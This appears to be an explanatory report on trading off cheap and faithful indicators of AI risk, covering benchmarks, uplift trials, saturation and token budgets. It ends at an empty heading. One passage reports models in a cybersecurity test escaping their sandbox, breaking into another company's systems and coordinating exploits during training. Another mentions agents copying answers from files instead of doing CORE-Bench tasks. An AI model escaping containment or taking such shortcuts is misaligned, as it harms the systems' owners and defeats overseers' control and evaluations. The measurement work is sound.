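# Cheap and Faithful Indicators of AI Risk: How to Choose Between Them

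## What indicators of AI risk measure, and what they cost

An indicator of AI risk is a quantity people observe to judge a danger they cannot observe directly. Indicators range in cost from very little to millions of dollars. In biology, for example, researchers have used two very different methods to study whether AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a model gets the mark only if it selects exactly the right ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions that don't need images. A model can finish a test like this in about an hour.

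In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience work in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Participants had no protocol and had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce virus particles, using an inventory that included irrelevant reagents. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

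The AI in both cases was a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and work with language. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers count tokens to measure a model's work, and usually charge by the token. An AI agent is a language model that can act over many steps. For example, it can read a file, run a command, look at the result and try something else if the command failed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators score the same way for every model, so that people can compare this year's model with last year's. The virology test is a benchmark, but the laboratory trial is not, because its outcome depended on the participants' manual skill and judgement as well as on the model's answers.

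### Risk, fidelity and burden

This report uses "risk" in its ordinary engineering sense, the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. The underlying risk of AI is then the probability of harm from AI combined with its severity, given who has access and what safeguards exist. Access and safeguards matter because a model that anyone can download and a model behind filters and identity checks may get identical test scores but pose quite different risks.

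For deliberate misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break risk into four factors. In simplified form:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As a hypothetical example, if 100 groups each attempt two attacks a year, succeed 1 per cent of the time and do $5 million of damage with each success, the expected damage is $10 million a year. A model that raises the chance of success to 2 per cent doubles that to $20 million. If the model also makes attacks easy enough for another 100 groups to start attempting them, the expected damage doubles again to $40 million. A test of the model's ability would not detect this second doubling.

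Fidelity is how closely changes in an indicator follow changes in the underlying risk. It resembles what psychologists call validity, a concept that *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. According to the paper, we can directly measure a model's accuracy on a given set of algebra questions, but "mathematical reasoning" is a construct, an abstraction we can measure only through indicators. The further a claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs. Risk is also a construct, and it is far removed from what we can measure directly. Because nobody can look up its true value, nobody can directly calculate an indicator's fidelity. People have to argue for it from how the indicator works and how it compares with measures closer to harm.

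Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, say that an evaluation should reflect real conditions, detect changes in a model's performance, be clearly linked to the risk in question and meet the standards of measurement science. An older test may no longer detect changes in performance, because once every leading model passes it, further improvements don't change the scores.

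The burden of a measurement is the money, time, expert labour and computing it requires, plus its intrusion on the developer. Mougan and colleagues, many of whom work at the European AI Office, count intrusion separately from resources because an evaluation may require access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupt a service. They would also weigh the whole burden against the size of the company.

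The two biology measures differ less in cost than one might expect. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build. Its estimate for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, is $2.9 million. Benchmarks save money when they are reused, because running one on another model is cheap, though less so for agents, which take many steps over each task. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports agent costs of several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and over $2,200 for the most expensive model on a longer benchmark. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), 242 runs cost about $46,000, or about $190 each.

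The trial mainly required time and people. It took a team of four more than a year, and METR counted four new leading models released while it ran. However, biology benchmarks used to be useful largely because they showed that models did worse than experts, and models now beat most such benchmarks within months.

### The chain from computing to damage

Several steps lie between the building of a model and a harm. In simplified form they run:

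computing → ability on test tasks → help to a real person → a completed harmful act → recorded damage

Developers use computing power to train a model, and the model gains abilities, some of which show up on tests. Someone uses the model and gets further than they would have without it. That person carries out a harmful act, and someone else eventually notices the damage and records it.

The inference can fail at every arrow. A model may answer experts' questions well and still be of little use to a beginner who cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A beginner who learns to grow a virus may lack the materials or the desire to do anything worse. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places each actor on a ladder below a gate, which is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible. Money, expertise and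 equipment are rungs, and AI can add a few more. A state laboratory starts near the top and a novice near the bottom, so the same few rungs may be enough for the laboratory to reach the gate but useless to the novice.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' judgement of how much of AI's help in the laboratory would carry over into harm. If a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, they would associate that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

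Five indicators measure different parts of the chain. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A benchmark score measures how well a model does on test tasks. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI model and what similar people achieve without one. Red-team findings are the dangerous behaviours that testers find when they try to elicit them. An incident count is the number of reported cases in which an AI system failed or someone misused it.

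| Indicator | What it observes | Rough cost | Time | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations spent on training | Very little for the developer, who has the records | Developers can forecast it before training | Every link after computing |
| Benchmark score | Share of fixed tasks a model gets right | $0.4 million to $2.9 million to build a biology benchmark; hundreds of dollars or more to run an agent benchmark | Hours to days per model | Help to real people, harmful acts, damage |
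| Red-team findings | Dangerous behaviour that testers can bring out | Mainly experts' wages and access to the model | Days to months, depending on depth | How many people would try, success outside the test, damage |
| Uplift | Difference in people's results with and without a model | $1.9 million for the laboratory trial | Eight weeks of sessions; over a year with preparation | Intent to harm, completed acts, damage |
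| Incident count | Reported failures and misuse | Staff time to collect and sort reports | A wait for the harm, its discovery and its disclosure | Unreported harm and harm still to come |

Red-team findings can relate to more than one link, because testers may probe for an ability or attack the safeguards around a model. Those safeguards affect the underlying risk, but neither training compute nor an ordinary benchmark score reflects them. An uplift study can leave them out too. Hong and colleagues, for example, ran their models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

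Incident counts arrive late, although they might be expected to have the highest fidelity because they lie nearest to harm. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models did this themselves, so the chain did not include the link "help to a real person". According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had been coordinating exploits over shared infrastructure weeks before the attack. OpenAI patched the immediate holes and resumed training. An outsider who relied on public incident reports would have learned none of this until the disclosure.

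Waiting for incidents is no use for the rarest and worst harms. Murray and colleagues find very little data on harm that AI has caused, and the lack of biological attacks in recent years gives them only an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A high-fidelity measure therefore has to change when the risk changes, and an indicator further up the chain can do this better than an incident count, even though it captures less of the harm.

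### Who relies on indicators, and why they mostly watch capability

AI developers use indicators to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Since 2023 they have published safety frameworks, which set out thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve of these frameworks and finds capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold describes something a model might become able to do. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. Developers use benchmark scores, red-team findings and uplift results as evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold.

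Lawmakers have adopted the same approach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice has its signatories define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and makes estimates of the risk itself optional. The AI Act also uses a training-compute threshold and refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models in the higher-risk class have many more obligations. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the rules call for risk assessment but leave the method largely undefined.

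Indicators of AI risk rely heavily on capability, though few people in the field would equate the two. Touzet and colleagues use capability scores only as inputs to a risk estimate. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk" in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Developers could instead limit risk directly by setting a risk threshold, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why they cannot yet rely on one. A threshold might, for example, cap how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of damage. Aviation already uses such limits. American rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in about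 114,000 aircraft-years. But aviation has a long record of flights and well-understood ways of failing, and AI has neither, so estimates of AI risk remain highly unreliable. A limit on estimated risk might also tempt developers to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safeguards, and would use risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds.

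Capability also has the practical advantage that a developer can test it before release, while there is still time to add safeguards. The number of people who will attempt an attack becomes known only afterwards, if ever. Low capability is also strong evidence of safety along a given path, provided the test was fair, because a model that cannot do a task is unlikely to help anyone else do it. Companies relied on this reasoning in biology for some time. As METR points out, models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks, and a high score cannot rule out the danger or show how large it is. Anthropic's current policy comes closer to assessing risk itself, because it requires reports that consider capabilities alongside threats and safeguards and assess the overall level of risk. The company also concedes that it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will settle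 whether a model has passed a threshold.

Governments also use indicators to see where the technology is heading, without a threshold in mind. The report by Bengio and colleagues tracks capabilities alongside evidence of harm, with advice from nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, according to CSIS, that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. A ministry uses a growth rate like that to judge how soon defences have to be ready.

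## Why an indicator can understate growth as well as level

An indicator has a level error when its estimate of risk is too low or too high at one moment, and a growth error when its estimate rises more slowly or more quickly than risk does. Either error can occur without the other. For example, an indicator that understates risk by the same proportion every year still gives the right growth rate, so a ministry that plans its defences from that rate can still use it.

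In early 2020, official counts missed many COVID-19 infections, so they could understate both the level and the growth of the epidemic. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments restricted contact. They didn't need to know how many infections the counts missed, because missing a constant share of infections doesn't change the doubling time. A country that detects one infection in ten records 100 cases when 1,000 people catch the virus and 200 when 2,000 do. But if detection falls to one in twenty while infections double, the count stays at 100 and the epidemic seems to have stopped growing. *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* points out that when health services miss a growing share of cases, early restrictions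 look more effective than they are, and governments may delay stricter ones.

### The gap between an indicator and the risk

Let R be the underlying risk and I the indicator's estimate of it, both in the same units, such as expected dollars of damage per year. The gap between them is

g = ln R − ln I

where ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is zero when the indicator is right, 0.69 when it reads half the truth, and negative when it reads too high. The rate of change of ln R is the proportional growth rate of R, and the same goes for I, so

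growth rate of R − growth rate of I = rate of change of g

An indicator therefore understates growth exactly when g is rising. If the indicator reads too low, this depends on whether the gap is widening, not on how wide it already is.

The invented numbers below show one series of indicator readings and two histories of risk that could lie behind it.

| Year | Indicator | Risk if the indicator always reads half the truth | Risk if the shortfall doubles each year |
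|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 6,400 |

In the third column, risk is always twice the reading and g stays at 0.69, so the indicator grows at the same rate as risk. In the last column, risk is 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times the reading, so it quadruples every year while the indicator doubles. Someone who watches the indicator alone cannot tell which history is real.

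One expensive study would not help much. An agency that commissioned one in year 0 would learn that the true figure was 100, twice the indicator's reading, and could double every later reading. By year 3 its corrected estimate would be 800, which is either exactly right or eight times too low. The agency would have to repeat the study at a later date to find out whether the gap is changing.

The formula assumes common units, but few indicators are measured in units of risk. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) review 210 benchmarks and warn that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm users encounter. The choice of scale matters even for a plain test score. A rise from 50 to 67 per cent increases the score by about a third but doubles the odds of success, from 1:1 to about 2:1, so an analyst can create or remove a growth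 error just by changing the scale.

Murray and colleagues get round this by asking experts to convert benchmark scores into probabilities that can be used in a risk estimate. They pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and ask, for each one, how likely a given step of an attack would be to succeed if that task were the hardest the model could do. The answers reflect the experts' view of attackers and defences on the day they gave them, so the gap can start to change again afterwards.

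Economists have had a long argument about widening measurement gaps. Growth in American output per hour slowed by more than 1¾ percentage points a year after 2004, and some people blamed the statistics for missing the benefits of information technology. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found plenty of mismeasurement, but it had mattered even more before 2004, so correcting for it made the slowdown slightly worse. They wanted to explain a change in growth rather than growth itself, so they needed to know whether the error in growth had increased. Similarly, proof that an AI benchmark misses a great deal establishes an error in level, but not whether the benchmark misses more each year.

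### What makes the gap widen

One cause is that benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the same improvement in a model raises its score less near the top. In the invented example below, a model's odds of success double every year on both a benchmark task and a much harder task, where the odds start 100 times lower.

| Year | Odds on a benchmark task | Benchmark score | Success on the harder task |
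|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 2:1 | 67% | 2% |
| 2 | 4:1 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 8:1 | 89% | 7% |
| 4 | 16:1 | 94% | 14% |
| 5 | 32:1 | 97% | 24% |

The model improves at a steady pace, but its yearly gains on the benchmark shrink from 17 points to 3. Whether this misleads anyone about risk depends on which tasks an attack needs. If it needs only the easy tasks, it already succeeds 94 per cent of the time in year 4, so the risk has little room to grow. If it needs the harder task, its chance of success rises about 24-fold over the five years, while the benchmark score less than doubles. The score is also far above this second attack's chance of success in every year. A reader who treated the score as that chance would overestimate the risk and underestimate its growth.

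Converting scores back into odds undoes the compression, at least on a perfect test. Real tests contain faulty questions, and METR (2026) notes that these could cap a benchmark's scores at 98 per cent. A model that would score 97 per cent without the faulty questions would then score about 95, which converts to odds of 19:1 instead of 32:1, and no model could show odds above 49:1. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted curves to the best scores on two tests, and they level off at 94 per cent for MMLU and 92 per cent for GPQA Diamond.

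The gap between measured and full ability can also widen because evaluators hold their own effort constant. The effort that goes into bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. It includes work on prompts and tools, as well as the test budget, which is the number of tokens a model may use on a task. Suppose that, on the standard budget, last year's model could do tasks that take a person 1 hour, and this year's model can do tasks that take 2 hours. On a larger budget, the figures are 1.5 hours and 6 hours. The standard test would show ability doubling when it had quadrupled. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that the growth trend in hacking tasks was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The reason it gives is that tasks that take people longer need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest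 tasks first, and those are the tasks that new models are just becoming able to do.

Risk can also grow through a factor the indicator leaves out, such as the number of people who attempt an attack. Risk is roughly the product of ability, access, use and the weakness of safeguards. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the growth rate of risk is roughly the sum of the growth rates of these factors. An indicator that measures only ability misses growth in the other three factors.

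Yu and colleagues work through a real case, the cost of copyright claims against a company that runs a chatbot. The model failed 0.6 per cent of the benchmark's copyright tests. The researchers multiplied this by the share of users' requests that try to get round the safeguards, the chance of a lawsuit, 3.6 million queries a year and the typical damages, to get roughly $10,000 a year. On a platform with a million daily users, the estimate would be at least 100 times as large, while the benchmark result would still be 0.6 per cent.

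Delay is a less straightforward cause of understated growth. An indicator that shows risk as it was some time ago will be too low whenever risk is growing, but if the growth is steady, it will be too low by a constant factor. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* gives the example of deaths recorded three weeks after the cases. If the epidemic doubles every two weeks, the estimated fatality rate is about 2.8 times too low, and the error stays that size as long as the epidemic keeps growing at that rate.

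A constant delay understates growth only when growth is speeding up. Suppose reports arrive eight months late and risk, after doubling every eight months, starts to double every four. For the next eight months the reports still show the old rate, and by the end they understate the level of risk by a factor of four instead of two. After that, the reports show the new rate, but they still understate the level by a factor of four. This matters for AI because growth may well be speeding up. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months.

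### What makes growth look too fast

Other mechanisms can make an indicator overstate growth. Developers may train a model on the test questions, deliberately or because the questions are on the internet, which raises its score without any matching rise in ability. As with under-reporting, this distorts measured growth only if the proportional effect changes from one generation of models to the next. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) questions the common belief that keeping test questions private protects a benchmark from saturating, which is some reason to think leaks are not the main cause of rising scores.

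Evaluators can also try harder over time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual test budget for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from 100,000 tokens to 1 million. The difference between an early score and a later one therefore reflects the bigger budget as well as the better model. More thorough reporting can have the same effect. Pellis and colleagues note that when Italian towns began testing people without symptoms, recorded cases could have risen faster than infections for a while. Counts of AI incidents will also rise if more people look for incidents and report them.

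Better safeguards hold risk down while indicators of ability keep rising. If a model becomes twice as useful to attackers, but its filters let through 10 per cent of dangerous requests instead of 20, the risk from those requests stays the same.

A bottleneck that AI does not ease will not always distort an indicator's estimate of growth. Suppose an attacker must both design a weapon and obtain a rare material, and has a 1 per cent chance of getting the material. If AI raises the chance of a working design from 10 to 40 per cent, the chance of a completed attack rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. Both quadruple, so a test of design alone overstates the level of risk but not its growth. An indicator does overstate growth when the bottleneck limits how much the whole task can speed up. Suppose planning and laboratory work take ten weeks each. If AI cuts planning to one week, a test of planning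 shows a tenfold improvement, but the whole project shortens only from 20 weeks to 11, which is less than twice as fast.

METR (2026) tried to measure level error and growth error separately for SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark. Four maintainers of the software projects reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human repairs that the projects had accepted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After this adjustment, the approval rate for AI repairs was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, which is firm evidence that the score is too high as a measure of useful work.

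The evidence on growth is much weaker. Approvals rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A difference in points per year is also not quite the right test. If scores rise from 40 to 80 per cent while approvals rise from 20 to 40, scores gain twice as many points, but both double and g does not change.

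### The argument that cheap indicators understate growth

The case for distrusting the growth shown by cheap indicators comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The gap between cheap indicators and the underlying risk is not constant.
2. The things that widen the gap get stronger as models improve.
3. Nothing offsets them fully.
4. So the gap widens, and cheap indicators understate how fast risk is growing.

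The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but people can reasonably doubt each of them.

Time horizons are the best evidence against premise 1. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon for 50 per cent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons for 80 per cent success were about five times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in other fields differed in level but followed broadly similar trends. If each step towards realism lowers the level without changing the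 growth rate, the step from tests to actual harm may do the same.

That inference goes well beyond the evidence, because all these comparisons set one kind of test against another, and none includes attackers, safeguards or the spread of access. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the full range of work that software engineers do. Growth rates described as "similar" can also differ widely. In several software and reasoning fields, METR found doubling times between two and six months, which over a year is the difference between 64-fold and fourfold growth.

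A costly measure would settle premise 1 if researchers repeated it on several generations of models, with the same method each time, alongside the cheap one. Pellis and colleagues had a similar comparison for Italy. Counts of occupied hospital and intensive care beds, which depend less on who gets tested, grew there at similar rates to confirmed cases. That was good evidence that the gap in the case counts was steady.

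Premise 2 is easiest to believe about ceilings. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that AI progress uses up the tests that measure it, and that the human judgement needed to write harder questions is scarce. But a test can still be informative after models reach full marks. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a language model compared the records of how different models had solved tasks that they all got right. Its comparisons predicted how the models would do on harder tasks with about a fifth of the error of a forecast from scores alone. Evaluators who read the working as well as the answers could therefore keep an old benchmark useful for longer. However, in a trial on past data, the method underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so it would have missed a jump in ability when a warning was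 most needed.

The effect of fixed budgets varies a lot from one kind of task to another. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, more than 600-fold and gained 0.3 points. One of the two models in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gained almost nothing from a larger budget on a set of hacking challenges. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) even found a case where a larger budget lowered success. When they let five inexpensive models write three programs and choose the best, success fell by 8.6 points compared with a single attempt, mostly because the models sometimes failed to name a choice. When the researchers kept the first available program in such cases, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points.

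A fixed budget might also miss less over time. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, so the same budget now goes further. But newer models could also solve more and harder tasks on all six, and those tend to need more tokens. AISI found that extra budget rarely changed results in hacking tests before November 2025 but has mattered a great deal since. So premise 2 may hold for hacking from a certain date but not for medical advice. Evaluators can check this by running successive models on the same tasks with small and large budgets and seeing whether the ratio between the two results grows with each generation.

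Premise 3 is the weakest of the three because people react to what indicators show. Developers' safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable, so if the frameworks work, the weakness of safeguards falls as ability rises. Evaluators also replace benchmarks on which models score near the maximum and raise budgets that have become too tight.

These reactions are uneven. A filter on a company's servers does nothing about a model that anyone can download and run. When evaluators change a test, the indicator jumps, so it overstates growth in the year of the change and may understate it in the years between changes. Evaluators also have good reasons not to change a test. AISI knows that its limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do, but has kept it so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the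 test hits its ceiling and the institute can no longer calculate a time horizon.

To decide whether premise 3 holds, we need to estimate how much each omitted factor changes in a year and multiply the results. Suppose the number of users grows by half, so that the direction of the error depends on how well the safeguards work. If better filters cut the share of dangerous requests that get through by 40 per cent, the combined effect is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the gap shrinks and an indicator of ability slightly overstates the growth of risk. If the filters cut that share by only 20 per cent, the combined effect is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the indicator understates growth.

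## Benchmark scores: full marks and limited test budgets

Measuring growth in what models can do requires comparable results from several dates, and benchmarks provide them more cheaply than any other test. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, ran six models from three generations on five benchmarks with the same tools and budgets, and added earlier hacking results for ten models. Based on METR's estimate, repeating Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial for six models would cost about $11 million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that a single attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average, even with a budget of 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

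A cheap and repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of what the test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 per cent came with any evidence of validity. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

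A flaw like that may not distort measured growth if it affects every model equally. Neglecting statistics harms growth estimates more directly, and only 16 per cent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. If two models each score around 80 per cent on a 100-question test and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a 5-point gain from one model to the next could easily be luck.

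### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. To measure this, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* compares the best model's score with the fifth best:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The index runs from 0 to 1, and the paper calls saturation high at 0.7 or above. If the best model gets 95 per cent on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth best gets 92, the standard error is 7.8 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86. The standard error is so large because the paper treats the 400 questions as 20, the square root of 400. Otherwise a few very large benchmarks would dominate the results.

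By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. High saturation was only somewhat more common among older benchmarks. It affected 43 per cent of those less than two years old and 55 per cent of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own.

Among benchmarks of a similar age, those with more questions were less saturated, and so were those put together by experts. The result for size comes partly from the formula, though, since the same two scores would give an index of 0.48 with 10,000 questions instead of 400. Asking for free answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference, and neither did avoiding questions generated from templates. Keeping the questions private did not help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to settle the matter.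 Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

The figure of 29 depends on the paper's choices. Ignoring differences in size hardly changed the ranking of benchmarks, but it left only 23 per cent of them in the same one of five saturation bands. The index also measures how closely the leading models' scores bunch together, and they can bunch at a low score. The paper calls this stagnation, and a new kind of model may get the scores moving again. In the meantime, a stagnant benchmark shows no growth, just like a saturated one.

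Saturation can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered a useful task. When models saturate a test of dangerous ability, evaluators still learn that the ability is present, but they can no longer measure with that test how fast it grows from there.

This happened with hacking tests in spring 2026. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some of the comparisons behind this claim used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that many of the benchmarks were close to saturated. Newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap between the models.

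The new tests did not stay informative for long. The commentator Alex Goryachev reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 per cent for its predecessor. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* had listed the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as not yet saturated, but by September OpenAI's president was calling the benchmark's third version saturated, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index, which warns that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

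### Faulty tasks and shortcuts in CORE-Bench

Near-perfect scores can also reveal faults in a benchmark. CORE-Bench asks an AI agent to reproduce a result from a scientific paper, using the paper's own code and data. At the hardest level, the agent has to work out which software to install and what to run. After agents came close to full marks on the 45 hard tasks, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of the agents' work for *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They found 15 tasks with errors, including some with wrong reference answers and some that no one could solve. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts. In some, the answer was in a file that came with the task, so an agent could copy it without running any code.

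Errors lower scores and shortcuts raise them, so their effects partly cancel out. Both mattered more as agents improved, because earlier agents rarely got far enough to run into the errors or exploit the shortcuts. These faults could therefore distort how fast scores rise as well as the scores themselves.

The researchers corrected the benchmark and added new tasks, for a total of 39. The best agent solved all of them, and the next four each solved 38. The researchers also wrote 19 tasks, mostly from other fields such as physics and engineering, and the five best agents each solved at least 17. The high scores on the original benchmark therefore reflected real skill at this job, despite the benchmark's faults. But 39 tasks are too few to show how reliable an agent is, since a score of 38 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from one in 200 to about one in eight.

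Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent of the tasks with one scaffold and 51 per cent with another, called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, solved every task with CORE-Agent and 82 per cent with a different scaffold. Giving every model the same scaffold can therefore favour one model over another. If developers instead adapt their scaffolds to a benchmark's tasks, scores can rise faster than general ability.

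Evaluators can still learn from a benchmark after accuracy reaches the ceiling. Two agents that both solved 38 tasks differed in cost by about 60 per cent, and a cheaper agent lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82 per cent with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so an attacker could solve more tasks by trying both. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which people worked about twice as fast with an agent, a benefit that the accuracy scores could not have measured.

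### Success as a curve over tokens

A limited test budget can cause the opposite problem to saturation by making a benchmark harder than it should be. When a model runs out of tokens, the evaluator records a failure, even if the model would have solved the task with a larger budget.

To find out how much this matters, AISI gives models a very large budget and records how many tokens they have used when they first solve each task. It can then work out the success rate for any smaller budget and plot a curve of success rate against tokens. An ordinary benchmark score is one point on that curve. A larger budget would change little if the curve is flat at that point, but if it is still rising, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

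In the hacking tests that AISI ran for its study with Irregular, success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only with a budget of 50 million tokens rather than 10 million. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That rise, about 5 points per doubling, could take a model past a developer's safety threshold.

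A cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks tend to need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time people take with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task. Tasks that took people ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a budget that is ample for a half-hour task may run out partway through a five-hour one. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, 12 times AISI's standard budget of 2.5 million. The models would have failed under the standard budget regardless of their skill.

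Newer models gain more from extra tokens because they use them better. Older agents lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches, so a larger budget mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. Newer agents are more likely to notice an error and try another approach. McFadyen and colleagues found that the scores of the two oldest models they tested on FrontierMath levelled off early, while those of later models generally kept improving. On five of six benchmarks, newer models also solved the tasks within their reach on a larger share of attempts. Under a tight token cap, measured scores therefore fall much further below full ability for newer models than for older ones.

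### What the cap does to measured growth

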